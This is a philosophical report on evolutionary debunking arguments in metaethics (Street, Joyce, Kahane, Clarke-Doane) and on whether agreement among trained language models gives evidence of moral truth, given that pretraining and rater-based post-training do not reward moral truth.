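# Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Moral Agreement Among Trained AI Models

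## What is a debunking argument, and why apply one to trained models?

Evolutionary debunking arguments in moral philosophy start from the claim that natural selection shaped human moral beliefs. Selection favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce, and a moral belief can do that without being true. Debunkers conclude that people have less reason to trust their moral beliefs than they suppose, and perhaps no reason at all. Sharon Street and Richard Joyce each published a well-known version in 2006.

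A similar worry now applies to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Models from different companies often give the same answer to a moral question. *Do language models have consistent moral views* reports that three models (Llama, Mistral Large and Qwen) agreed noticeably on ten dilemmas from philosophy, each turned into a yes-or-no question. On a larger set of 500 items, Machidon (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that models often matched the majority verdict of human annotators but gave different reasons for it. When systems built by rival firms all judge an act to be wrong, people may count that as some evidence that the act is wrong.

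The usual reply is that the models only repeat what they learned in training. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the similarity between models to statistical patterns in the text they share, and warns against reading it as a universal moral faculty. Dogkas goes further in *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, describing language models as statistical mirrors of human norms, with no moral beliefs and no grasp of moral truth.

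Much the same reply applies to people. Hasan mentions in *Awesome Evidence for Morality* that agreement between humans and AI might come from shared human data, and agreement between living things from shared evolution. Anyone who uses the reply against models therefore has to consider what it implies about humans.

### The belief pill

The standard illustration comes from Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), in a passage that Sinclair quotes in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. Suppose one pill makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo, and another makes them believe he lost. You have gone through life believing he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce thinks the discovery should undermine your faith in the belief, even though it does not show that the belief is false.

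Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, and discovering that you believe this only because of a pill doesn't make it false. But you have to stop relying on the belief until you have checked it, because the pill gave you no evidence about the battle. You also shouldn't switch to believing that Napoleon won, since someone who had taken a pill for that belief would have no evidence for it either.

One might object that evolution does not implant single beliefs in this way. It gives people a capacity for moral thinking, or a tendency to think along certain lines, and experience shapes the particular beliefs. Joyce responds with a variant, a "concept pill" that makes you form beliefs about Napoleon, while triggers in your surroundings determine at random which ones. In Joyce's view, those beliefs are no better justified. The variant also fits a language model better, since training mostly does not install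 moral verdicts one at a time.

Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and justification) call such a discovery a defeater, meaning information that takes away some or all of the justification for a belief. Pollock's *Justification and Defeat* (1994) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, a woman believes that there is a sheep in a field until the owner tells her that there are no sheep there. An undercutting defeater removes the support for a belief without showing the belief to be false. In Pollock's example, you see an object that looks red, then learn that red lights are shining on it and that such lights can make things look red when they are not. You lose your reason for thinking the object is red without gaining a reason to think it is some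 other colour.

Pollock also says that an undercutting defeater attacks the assumption that you wouldn't have your evidence unless your conclusion were true. When you infer that something is red because it looks red, you assume that it wouldn't look red unless it were red. Learning about the lights gives you a reason to doubt that assumption. In Joyce's case, the assumption is "I wouldn't believe that Napoleon lost unless he had", and the pill makes it false. With the models, it is "they wouldn't all agree on this verdict unless it were true".

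### Kahane's schema

A debunking argument, then, is an argument that a belief loses its justification because of how it came about. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, reduces such arguments to two premises and a conclusion. Slightly reworded, they run:

*Causal premise.* Process X explains why S believes that p.

*Epistemic premise.* X is an off-track process.

*Conclusion.* S's belief that p is unjustified.

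An off-track process produces beliefs but has no tendency to produce true ones. Tossing a coin to decide what to believe is the plainest case, but an off-track process need not be random. Kahane gives the example of a doting mother who thinks that whatever her son does is admirable, and would think so even if he did the opposite. Her belief is predictable, but it doesn't depend on his merits.

Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives a non-moral example that fits the schema well. You read a book about events on a distant planet and believe what it says, then learn that it is a novel whose author had no information about any distant planet. The causal premise is that the novel explains your beliefs about the planet. The epistemic premise is that making things up without access to the facts is off-track. So your beliefs are unjustified, even if every page happens to be accurate. If a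 friend has read the same novel and agrees with you in every detail, that agreement does not make either of your beliefs justified.

The causal premise of a debunking argument has to establish that an off-track process explains the belief so fully that it leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. Finding some causes unconnected with the belief's truth isn't enough, because every belief has such causes. Kahane imagines that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that does nothing to discredit relativity. Kahane also considers the speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the disease started Marx thinking, he may later have found good reasons for those views, and those reasons may be what kept him convinced. Dismissing the views because of the disease would commit the genetic fallacy, which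 confuses the causes of a belief with the reasons for it.

Kahane argues that the origin of a moral belief matters because people eventually have no further reasons to give for it. Asked why pain is bad, most people can only say that it seems so. If a belief rests only on an intuition like this, an off-track explanation of the intuition removes the belief's justification. That doesn't justify believing the opposite, and other people's belief in the opposite may have an off-track explanation too.

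### Why moral realists are the usual target

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005, revised July 2026) defines it more weakly, as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true, and says that only some accounts add independence. The encyclopedia's *Moral Anti-Realism* distinguishes this "minimal" realism from a "robust" kind that includes the objectivity of moral facts. Debunkers mostly target robust realism, which is what "realism" means in this report.

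This independence is from people's opinions and feelings about the moral claim, not from minds altogether. A realist can hold that torture is wrong because it hurts, but denies that torture would become acceptable if everybody came to approve of it.

Debunking arguments threaten moral realists because realists believe in moral truths that don't depend on human attitudes, and evolution could have shaped our moral beliefs without tracking those truths. Kahane points out that if human attitudes are the source of value, they have no independent truth to track, so it makes little sense to worry that their origins were unreliable. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, compare this to etiquette. Nobody tries to debunk beliefs about table manners by tracing their history, because people's attitudes determine what good manners are. If those attitudes had been different,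 good manners would have been too.

Debunkers can therefore draw different conclusions. Korman separates sceptical debunking arguments, which aim to show that our beliefs in some area are unjustified, from conditional ones, which aim to show only that a certain kind of theorist has to regard them as unjustified. With the "Darwinian dilemma", Street argues that realists can neither deny nor satisfactorily explain a link between natural selection and moral truth. Street uses this to argue against realism, not to show that people's values are unjustified. Joyce does conclude that moral judgements themselves are unjustified.

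Sinclair thinks the argument doesn't need realism as a premise, only the weaker assumption that moral judgements are the kind of thing that can be justified, which some anti-realists also accept. That seems right about the form of the argument, but the worry that our faculties might have missed the moral truth is still strongest for the realist.

### From agreement to truth

Philosophers were arguing about moral convergence among humans long before language models existed. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* lists discussions from J. L. Mackie in 1977 onwards. Appeals to moral agreement rely on the same reasoning we use when witnesses agree, and a little arithmetic shows both the strength and the weak point of that reasoning.

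A witness who answers yes-or-no questions correctly four times in five, whichever answer is correct, is four times as likely to say "yes" when the true answer is yes as when it is no. A "yes" from this witness therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by 4. If five such witnesses judge separately and all say yes, their answers multiply the odds by 4⁵, or 1,024, so someone who began with even odds should be more than 99.9% confident that the answer is yes. In general, if each witness is right with probability *r*, then *n* matching answers multiply the odds by (*r*/(1 − *r*))ⁿ, provided the witnesses make their mistakes independently.

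Suppose instead that four of the five copied the fifth without investigating. Their answers would have matched the fifth's whether or not it was right, so all five multiply the odds by only 4, as one answer would, and confidence should stop at 80%. If the fifth witness had tossed a coin, the multiplier would be 1, and the five answers would provide no evidence. A rival explanation of agreement thus weakens the evidence without giving any reason to think the answer is wrong. This makes it an undercutting defeater, and its strength varies because witnesses can share some of their sources and not others.

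Derek Parfit applied this reasoning to evolution. Most people would prefer a great pain in the past to a smaller one in the future. Parfit thought such attitudes to time were irrational and saw an obvious evolutionary explanation for them. In a passage that Kahane quotes, Parfit says that this explanation does not show whether an attitude is justified, but it does defeat the argument that the attitude must be justified because everybody has it, since "we would all have this attitude even if it was not justified". Kahane finds this too weak, because if people's only ground for thinking the attitude justified is that it seems so to them, the explanation can remove that ground too.

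The difference between Parfit and Kahane also applies to models. Someone can hold that the models' agreement adds nothing to human moral opinion and still trust that opinion. Showing that the human opinion the models learned from is also untrustworthy requires a further argument.

The witness arithmetic assumes that the question has a right answer. Hasan argues that if minds of very different design arrived at the same moral intuitions, this would be some evidence that moral truths exist, because we would expect such convergence more in a world with moral facts than in one without them. Hasan grants that shared bias might explain the convergence, and claims only that we should shift our confidence somewhat. A commenter on the forum version of the essay, *Could we find evidence for moral realism*, objected that whoever can design minds can get them to believe any ethical framework. This objection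 is especially strong for language models, because developers try to shape how they answer moral questions.

### How a model comes by its verdicts

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts how passages from a large body of text continue, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make later predictions slightly better. The text contains a vast amount of human moral opinion. In post-training, developers tune the model on examples, ratings or written principles so that it behaves as they want.

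Either pretraining or post-training might explain why models agree, and people who say that models "only repeat" their training may mean either one. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* points to the pretraining text. *Reasoning or Rhetoric* (2026), which classified more than 600 responses from 13 models to six moral dilemmas, points to post-training instead. It calls the result "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models pick up the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models differ from one another and from a sample of US adults in the moral considerations they weigh, but could not determine which stage the differences came from.

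Kahane's schema works with any causal explanation of moral beliefs, including one unrelated to natural selection, so long as the process it describes does not track moral truth. *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism* quotes David Enoch's remark that "there is nothing essentially Darwinian about the Darwinian Dilemma", and Joyce's that the evolutionary part is strictly dispensable. Training is an obvious candidate for such a process, and its influence is easier to test than evolution's. Kahane describes the causal premise about evolution as an extremely ambitious empirical claim, and nobody can rerun human prehistory to test it, whereas researchers can train a second model on different text and compare the two models' answers.

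A debunking argument can be applied to trained models even if Dogkas is right that they have no beliefs. The belief it challenges can be that of a person who notices that the models agree and concludes that they are probably right.

If the models' agreement doesn't count as evidence because they share training, does agreement among humans also fail to count because humans share an evolutionary history? And do the replies realists use to defend human moral beliefs against the evolutionary argument also work for models?

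## How do evolutionary debunking arguments work?

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about everything that is good or gives people reasons to act, including morality. Street claims that natural selection has had an enormous influence on evaluative attitudes, such as desires, feelings of approval, and judgements about what one ought to do. Realists, who believe in evaluative truths independent of these attitudes, must either deny or assert that this influence is related to those truths. These two options make up the Darwinian dilemma.

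### How selection could shape values

An animal's evaluative judgements affect how many descendants it leaves. One that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would tend to get itself or its young killed. It would leave fewer descendants to inherit its tendencies than an animal that valued its own survival and that of its offspring. Street therefore expects natural selection to have acted on values throughout our evolutionary history.

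Human values are much as this would lead one to expect. Across cultures and periods, people tend to think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay good treatment. Street contrasts such judgements with logically possible opposites that people hardly ever hold, for instance that a kindness is a reason to do harm in return, or that altruists deserve punishment. Biologists can readily explain the judgements people do make. Kin selection favours helping relatives, who carry many of the same genes, and reciprocal altruism favours helping those who are likely to help in return. Street also mentions that chimpanzees seem to feel that grooming or food from another chimpanzee calls for a favour in return.

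Selection can act only on traits that parents pass on genetically, and Street doubts that a judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you" is one of them. Culture and upbringing probably explain most of why some people accept it and others don't. Our ancestors could inherit something older and simpler, a tendency to feel drawn towards certain responses without language or reflection. In Street's view, selection shaped these basic tendencies directly, and they then influenced the judgements that people make once they can reflect. People can also notice such a tendency in themselves and disown it. So the argument requires only that very different basic tendencies would have led to very different judgements, not that genes fix anyone's moral opinions.

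Darwin gave the classic example of such a difference in *The Descent of Man* (1871). In a passage that Kahane quotes, Darwin wrote that if people had grown up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Street adds that male lions often kill cubs that are not their own, and that the cubs' mothers soon afterwards accept those males as mates.

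The bee-like people would be as sure of their duties as we are of ours, and for the same kind of reason. A realist can say that both groups are right, because duties depend partly on circumstances and creatures who live in hives might have different ones. The example is a problem for realists who think the bee-like people would be mistaken, because the same kind of process that produced our convictions would then have led those people to false ones.

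### If selection has nothing to do with moral truth

Street compares the realist who denies any relation between natural selection and evaluative truth to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide the boat's course. The boat could reach Bermuda only by luck, because the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Selection likewise pushed human values towards whatever helped our ancestors reproduce. So many sets of values are possible that it would be an extraordinary fluke if the set that favoured reproduction were also the true one. Street concludes that, on this realist's view, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false.

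An undercutting defeater doesn't normally show that a judgement is probably false. That conclusion requires the further assumption that the truth was about equally likely to lie anywhere among the possible sets of values, which a realist needn't grant. But the weaker conclusion, that the judgements are unsupported, is still a serious problem for realists. It leaves them with no more reason to trust the judgements than someone whose boat has been drifting for weeks has to think that the island ahead is Bermuda.

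People have reflected on their values for thousands of years, and that reflection might correct for the influence of natural selection. Street replies that we can only test evaluative judgements against other evaluative judgements. If selection contaminated all of them, it also contaminated the ones we use to test the rest.

### Tracking and adaptive links

Street thinks realists do better to say that selection and moral truth are related. The obvious way to relate them is what Street calls the tracking account, on which our ancestors survived and reproduced partly because they could recognise evaluative truths. Street quotes Parfit's suggestion that selection may have favoured our ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's long neck. If so, the origins of our basic convictions would be no more worrying than the origins of our eyesight.

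The tracking account is a hypothesis about what happened in evolution, so Street compares it with a rival hypothesis. On the adaptive link account, evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because they connected circumstances with useful responses, much as a reflex pulls your hand off a hot surface or a Venus flytrap snaps shut on an insect. The judgement that you ought to help someone who has helped you works in a similar way, except that you experience the response as called for. It gets you to return the favour, which encourages further favours, and it has this effect whether or not you really ought to return the favour.

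Take the belief that parents have special duties to their children. On the tracking account, the belief spread because parents do have these duties and knowing this was an advantage. On the adaptive link account, it spread because parents who held it looked after their children, so more of the children survived.

Street prefers the adaptive link account partly because it is simpler, since it explains the same judgements without bringing in moral truths. She also finds it clearer. Noticing fires and predators helped our ancestors because both could injure or kill them. Many other truths are useless to an animal. For example, most organisms would use energy to sense very low-frequency electromagnetic waves and gain nothing from it. Moral truths, as many realists conceive of them, can't harm anyone in the way fires and predators can, so the realist has to explain why detecting them was useful.

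Some realists, known as naturalists, hold that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H₂O, and natural facts have effects. Street replies that naturalists must still say which natural fact is identical to the moral fact that parents should care for their children, and why perceiving it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. It seems simpler to say that parents who thought they should care for their children did so, and therefore left more surviving children.

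The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People have a deep tendency to favour their own group over outsiders, and many have come to think it unjustified. If they are right, the tracking account can't explain the tendency as the perception of a truth. The adaptive link account can explain it, because favouring one's group often meant helping relatives and people who would reciprocate. It also explains why nobody makes certain judgements, such as that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Believing them would have been useless or harmful. A defender of tracking can say that these judgements are false, but that doesn't explain why humans never came to believe them.

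Street holds that tracking is the only relation a realist can assert, because any other influence on our values would have pushed them away from the truth or in a direction unconnected with it. Realists who give third-factor replies reject this step and look for something that explains both what evolution favoured and what is good. Street instead gives up realism and holds that evaluative truth depends on our attitudes, so it is no surprise that the two match.

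### Could both accounts be true?

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that Street has not ruled tracking out. Street counts moral truths as an extra posit of the tracking account, but the dilemma assumes realism for the sake of argument, so moral truths exist whichever account is correct. If Street's complaint is instead that moral truths are superfluous or can't cause anything, Artiga thinks it is an old objection to realism and that evolution adds nothing to it. It is like arguing that our beliefs about angels can't track angels because a world without angels is simpler, when anyone who accepts that point about simplicity has already stopped believing in angels.

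Artiga is right that realists accept that there are moral truths before the dilemma begins. But not all realists accept that moral truths affect which animals survive, and many deny that moral truths have any effects at all. For these realists, the tracking account adds a further claim, and Street's demand for an explanation still applies.

Artiga's main argument is that the two accounts don't compete. Cockroaches have fine hairs at the rear that detect air movements, and they run away when the air moves as it does before an approaching predator. This mechanism evolved partly because the nerve signals coincided with real predators often enough, and partly because the signals made the insects run. Detecting predators without running would have been useless. Artiga takes the example from teleosemantics, a family of theories that use natural selection to explain what a mental state represents.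 If moral beliefs are evolved representations, then accuracy and useful behaviour can both help explain why we have them, so showing that they led to useful behaviour doesn't show that they failed to track moral truths. Artiga concludes only that the case against tracking fails, and doesn't claim that moral beliefs did track moral truths.

Tracking and usefulness can go together, as they do for the cockroach, which benefits from running away only if there is a predator. But in the moral case, returning a favour helps you if somebody has done you a favour and may do so again, whether or not you have a duty to return it. Street makes a similar distinction in a note, where our factual judgements keep track of who has helped us and our evaluative judgements supply the response. So the biology gives us reason to think that our ancestors kept track of favours, but not yet that they kept track of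 duties. A naturalist could close this gap by identifying the duty with some fact about cooperation, but would then have to defend the identification.

### Joyce's version

Street focuses on the content of our values, whereas Joyce asks why humans make moral judgements at all. *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout, reconstructs the answer in Joyce's earlier book, *The Myth of Morality* (2001). Selection first favoured helping relatives. By Hamilton's rule, such help spreads when *rB* > *C*, where *B* is the benefit to the recipient, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favours helping a sibling who gains more than twice what the helper loses. Selection then favoured helping unrelated people who would help in return, and being hostile to those who took help without giving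 any.

A desire to help would not have made people help reliably, because people get distracted or tired and have competing desires. A belief that they are required to help, whatever they want, works better. Joyce concludes that humans evolved a disposition to believe in moral obligations.

This alone doesn't show that moral beliefs are unjustified. Selection presumably favoured mathematical judgements too, and that is no reason to doubt them. Joyce's argument also needs the premise that moral judgements would have helped our ancestors to reproduce even if those judgements had not been true. To show why this matters, Joyce describes John, who is paranoid about Sally and would think she was out to get him whatever she did. Once we know this, John's opinion gives us no reason to think she is out to get him.

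Joyce's later work emphasises explanation. Kahane reports that Joyce finds nothing in the scientific literature on the evolution of the moral sense that assumes that anything was ever right or wrong. To explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that there was a lion behind a bush, we have to mention lions. But we can explain why it helped them to believe in obligations by citing the cooperation that the belief produced, without mentioning obligations. In a more recent version of the argument, which Sinclair discusses, Joyce says that we have no believable account of how moral facts could explain the processes behind moral judgements. Sinclair answers that this depends on what we may assume about moral truth, and that reasonable assumptions allow for at least part of such an account.

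Joyce's argument concerns only morality, and Kahane traces its sceptical conclusion to Joyce's view that moral words describe demands that hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. On that view, if we have no grounds for believing in such demands, we have no grounds for our moral beliefs. Joyce suggests that we might still keep morality as a useful fiction. Street thinks scepticism about all value is so implausible that it counts against the realism that led to it.

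Clarke-Doane objects in *Debunking Arguments: Mathematics, Logic, and Modal Security* that debunking a belief doesn't usually discredit realism about its subject. Suppose someone tells you about a new species of bird, and you then learn that he is a pathological liar. You stop believing what he told you, but you don't conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think. The objection shows that debunking alone won't refute realism. But Street also assumes that some of our evaluative judgements are justified. Anyone who accepts that premise and the rest of the argument has to give up realism, whereas in the bird example you can just give up the belief.

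### Did selection shape moral beliefs?

Street calls the evolutionary story speculative and argues for what would follow if it were roughly true. Most philosophers have accepted the causal premise on those terms and debated the rest of the argument. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, examined Street's and Joyce's evolutionary hypotheses and cast doubt on both.

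Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, accepts several of their criticisms but defends a more modest hypothesis, Chandra Sripada's Innate Biases Model. According to this model, humans evolved a general capacity for acquiring norms, along with biases that make some norms easier to adopt than others. The biases are mostly emotional, such as disgust at something or warmth towards someone, and they have less content than Street's basic tendencies. For example, Street thinks that when someone treats you well, you feel that this calls for good treatment in return. On the Innate Biases Model, you just feel well disposed towards the person, and your culture helps turn that feeling into a moral belief.

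Dale's main illustration is incest. Almost all recorded societies have some norm against it, but the norms vary a great deal. The Bedouins of the Arabian Peninsula encourage marriage between first cousins, while in some other societies the ban covers the whole tribe. If people inherited a specific rule, one would expect the norms to vary less. Some of the best evidence for an inherited aversion comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children grew up together. They very rarely married or had sex with each other, although nobody had told them not to. Dale attributes this to a human aversion to sex with people one grew up with, which normally keeps siblings apart but in this case was triggered by unrelated people.

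Other norms show the same mix of similarity and variation. Perhaps every society restricts harm in some way, but societies disagree about whom the restriction protects. Fessler and Navarrete found that meat was by far the most common target of food taboos across 78 cultures, though which meat people avoided differed from place to place. Disgust at meat would have protected our ancestors from infection.

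Dale thinks the same evidence counts against Joyce. Joyce relied on studies in which young children distinguish moral rules ("don't punch your friend") from conventional ones ("don't chew gum in class"). Later studies found that cultures draw this distinction in different places, and that some children don't draw it until their late teens. Brain scans haven't revealed a dedicated moral system either. In Dale's view, a general capacity for norms, plus biases of differing strength, fits these findings better than a specifically moral sense.

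Universality is weaker evidence of evolved biases than it may seem. Dale acknowledges that all known cultures use fire, and this doesn't show that we evolved a mechanism for using it. The Innate Biases Model is also easy to fit to the evidence, because it predicts both general similarity and variation in detail. Dale says the model would fail if different cultures had taboos about entirely different things. But we would also expect taboos to cover common subjects if societies had worked out their own rules for problems they all faced. For harm, Dale answers that hurting others often benefits people in the short term, so leaving them to discover for themselves that it is a bad idea would not have been a stable arrangement.

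Even if Dale is right, the causal premise is weakened to the claim that natural selection explains most of our moral beliefs to a significant extent. Dale grants that other influences may affect even our most basic moral attitudes, which might leave us something uncontaminated to work with when we reflect. The biases also explain some moral beliefs better than others. A bias against harming members of one's own group helps explain why societies have rules about harm at all, but not why one person thinks these rules protect foreigners and another doesn't. People want to know whether their beliefs about that kind of question are justified.

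Kahane points out that debunkers don't need any particular evolutionary story to be true. If our moral dispositions came from random changes in gene frequencies instead of selection, they would have even less to do with moral truth. Cultural influences would protect a belief from debunking only if they tracked the truth themselves. But Kahane thinks evolution affects some evaluative beliefs much more than others. If we can tell roughly which ones, we should lower our confidence in each belief in proportion to evolution's influence on it, and total scepticism would be an overreaction.

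### Four ways to be off-track

The epistemic premise is that selection is an off-track process with respect to moral truth. Shafer-Landau's *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* describes recent debunkers as claiming that evolutionary origins have no discernible connection with moral truths as realists understand them. The connection could be missing in several ways, and debunkers have relied on different ones. Each question below corresponds to a principle on which answering "yes" would undermine the belief.

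*Explanatory dispensability.* Can we explain why people hold the belief without supposing that it is true?

*Improbable coincidence.* Given how people came to hold the belief, would it be a fluke if it were true?

*Sensitivity.* Would people still hold the belief if it were false?

*Safety.* Could people easily have ended up with a false belief instead?

A belief is sensitive or safe when the answer to the corresponding question is no. The four questions often have the same answer. Suppose you look at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. You can explain your belief about the time without supposing that it is true, and its truth is a fluke. You would have believed the same thing at any other time, and you would have been wrong if you had looked ten minutes later.

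Joyce's later argument is about explanation, and Street's image of the drifting boat is about coincidence. Paranoid John's belief is insensitive, and so are moral beliefs, according to Michael Ruse. Clarke-Doane quotes him as saying that people would think and act the same way in a world without objective morality. Darwin's example of the hive bees suggests a problem with safety, because it seems to show that we could have held different moral beliefs.

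Clarke-Doane argues that sensitivity and safety are the wrong principles for debunkers to use against basic moral beliefs, which are beliefs about what makes things right or wrong in general, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun. Whether a particular person acted wrongly depends on what they did, and they could have done something else. But philosophers widely suppose that basic moral truths are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. If so, the question of whether we would still believe that torture for fun is wrong if it weren't wrong is about an impossible situation. On the standard theory of such conditionals, any claim about what would be the case in an impossible situation is true. So it is trivially true that we would not have held the belief if it had been false, which makes the belief sensitive.

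Debunkers could turn to a theory that takes impossible situations more seriously, but then sensitivity would discredit too many beliefs. In Clarke-Doane's example, if atoms arranged like a chair had somehow failed to make up a chair, we would still have believed that they did, yet nobody stops believing in chairs because of that.

Our moral beliefs are safe if we could not easily have had false ones. If the basic moral truths could not have been different, we could easily have had false beliefs about them only if we could easily have had different beliefs. The hive bees show that different beliefs were possible, but not that we could easily have had them, since humans would have needed a very different evolutionary history. Street's own evidence can even suggest that selection was bound to give us roughly the basic values we have. If it was, and if those values are correct, our beliefs about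 them are safe. Clarke-Doane notes that a debunking story may therefore, ironically, help the realist show that moral beliefs are safe. Clarke-Doane doesn't claim that our beliefs were inevitable, only that the debunker's explanation gives us no reason to think they weren't.

This objection doesn't apply to the principles about explanation and coincidence, because they don't require anyone to imagine that the moral truths were different. Suppose torture for fun is necessarily wrong and humans were bound to think so. One can still ask why the belief and the truth match. Jessica Isserow's *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism* (2019) presents the debunker as reasoning that if the causes of our moral beliefs are logically and causally independent of the moral truths, then any true moral beliefs we have are true by an unlikely coincidence.

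These two principles also differ from each other. Every truth of logic follows from every explanation, so our logical beliefs trivially meet the demand that their explanation imply their truth. Clarke-Doane points out that this doesn't explain why people are reliable about logic. Conversely, a successful third-factor reply would explain why moral beliefs match the moral truth even though that truth plays no part in producing them.

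Clarke-Doane doubts that appeals to coincidence or explanation can undermine moral beliefs without also raising doubts about their sensitivity or safety. He bases this on a principle he calls Modal Security, according to which information can undermine all our beliefs of some kind only by giving us reason to doubt that they are both sensitive and safe. He leaves open whether this principle is true.

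A variation on Joyce's belief pill raises a problem for Modal Security. Suppose everyone was bound to swallow a pill that makes them believe that certain hundred-digit numbers are prime, and the numbers are in fact prime. The numbers are necessarily prime, and nobody could easily have believed otherwise, so these beliefs are sensitive and safe. Yet someone who learns about the pill and has never tested the numbers seems to lose any reason to trust the beliefs. A defender of Modal Security might answer that this person can't tell whether the numbers are prime, and so has reason to doubt that the beliefs are safe. But a debunker could say the same about moral beliefs. So improbable coincidence looks like the debunker's best principle against realists who think that basic moral truths are necessary.

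### Global and local arguments

Street's and Joyce's arguments are global, since Street's covers every evaluative belief and Joyce's every moral one. A local debunking argument targets only some moral beliefs, usually to settle a dispute between moral theories. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, discuss why people think it worse to push a man in front of a runaway trolley than to divert the trolley so that it kills him, when either act would save five others. In Kahane's summary, Greene suggests that evolution gave us a strong aversion to close-range violence, which existed long before anyone could kill mechanically from a distance. Singer replies that it makes no moral difference how long a method of killing has existed.

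Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argue in a similar way against partiality, the view that people may give extra weight to their own and their families' interests. Selection would obviously favour this attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* raises the possibility that an evolved preference for kin underlies "family first" norms even where culture has heavily shaped them. It is much harder to see how selection could favour equal concern for everyone, since people who did as much for strangers as for their own children would tend to leave fewer descendants. Singer and de Lazari-Radek therefore think that evolution discredits partiality but not impartial benevolence, which they believe we grasp by reason.

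Kahane doubts that the debunking can stop there. Imagine a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his backyard isn't special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, this is no improvement. Similarly, if selection produced our concern for people close to us, and that makes the concern suspect, extending it to everyone doesn't make it less suspect.

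Greene asks whether we can go on neglecting distant children in need once we learn that an accident of evolution made us less sensitive to them. Kahane replies that our sensitivity to nearby children is also an accident of evolution. We could remove the inconsistency by caring about all of these children or none of them. The same argument applies to self-interest, because animals that look after themselves leave more offspring.

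A local debunker therefore has to explain why some moral beliefs escape debunking. Dale's weaker causal premise allows that selection doesn't explain every moral belief, so some could escape, but it doesn't specify which. Kahane also expects that removing all evolutionary influence would change our values far more than utilitarians such as Singer suppose.

According to Street, a cause unrelated to evolution creates a similar dilemma only if it meets two conditions. First, it must have influenced our values so extensively that realists would face scepticism if they called it a distortion. Second, there must be a better scientific explanation of that influence than the claim that it tracked the truth.

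## What is the parallel argument against trained models?

Training seems to meet both of Street's conditions. A language model starts with random internal numbers and produces gibberish, so every moral verdict it later gives depends on training in some way. Those verdicts also seem better explained by people having written similar ones in the training text, and raters having approved of them, than by training having tracked moral truth.

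Applied to models, Kahane's schema gives the following argument:

1. Training explains the moral verdicts that models give.
2. Training rewards models for predicting text and for winning the approval of raters, not for moral truth.
3. A process that doesn't reward moral truth is off-track with respect to it.
4. So the models' verdicts, and the agreement among them, are no evidence of moral truth.

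Line 1 is the causal premise, and lines 2 and 3 together support the epistemic premise. Line 4 is about evidence because the belief at stake belongs to the person who consults the models. Dale and Saad noted in 2024 that the literature on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems appropriate values, had not discussed evolutionary debunking. No published paper appears to compare selection and training in full, so this reconstruction is the report's own.

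### What training rewards

In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. The standard loss is the average negative log-probability of the next token, where a token is a word or part of a word:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and the sum runs over all of them. For each token *x*ₜ, *p* is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model gave high probabilities to the words people actually wrote.

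Suppose the phrase "breaking a promise is" is followed in the text by "wrong" in 90% of cases and by "fine" in the other 10%. A model that gives "wrong" a probability of 0.9 and "fine" 0.1 has an average loss of about 0.33 on that word, using natural logarithms. A model that gives "wrong" 0.99 and "fine" 0.01 has a loss of about 0.47, which is worse, even if breaking a promise is always wrong. If "fine" had followed in 90% of cases, the best prediction would be the reverse, because the loss depends on the model's probabilities and the words in the text, not on whether the sentences are true.

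In post-training, the reward often comes from people's judgements. Dale and Saad mention a system that learned to do a backflip by having people repeatedly judge which of two attempts looked more like one. This worked because people can see whether something is a backflip. A rater comparing two answers to a moral dilemma can't check them against the moral truth in the same way, and has to rely on their existing moral opinions.

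Training on mathematics does reward truth, because developers can check a model's answers automatically. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that ethical justifications have no such rule-based check. The researchers instead had a model argue about dilemmas and then compare pairs of its own arguments on several measures of quality. They acknowledge the risk that such training selects arguments for how they sound. According to the paper's subtitle, this training made models "decisive but pliable".

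Tests of finished models don't fill the gap. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate models' ethical competence and found that evaluations mainly test whether models match human judgements. A model that correctly disagreed with people would score lower on such a test.

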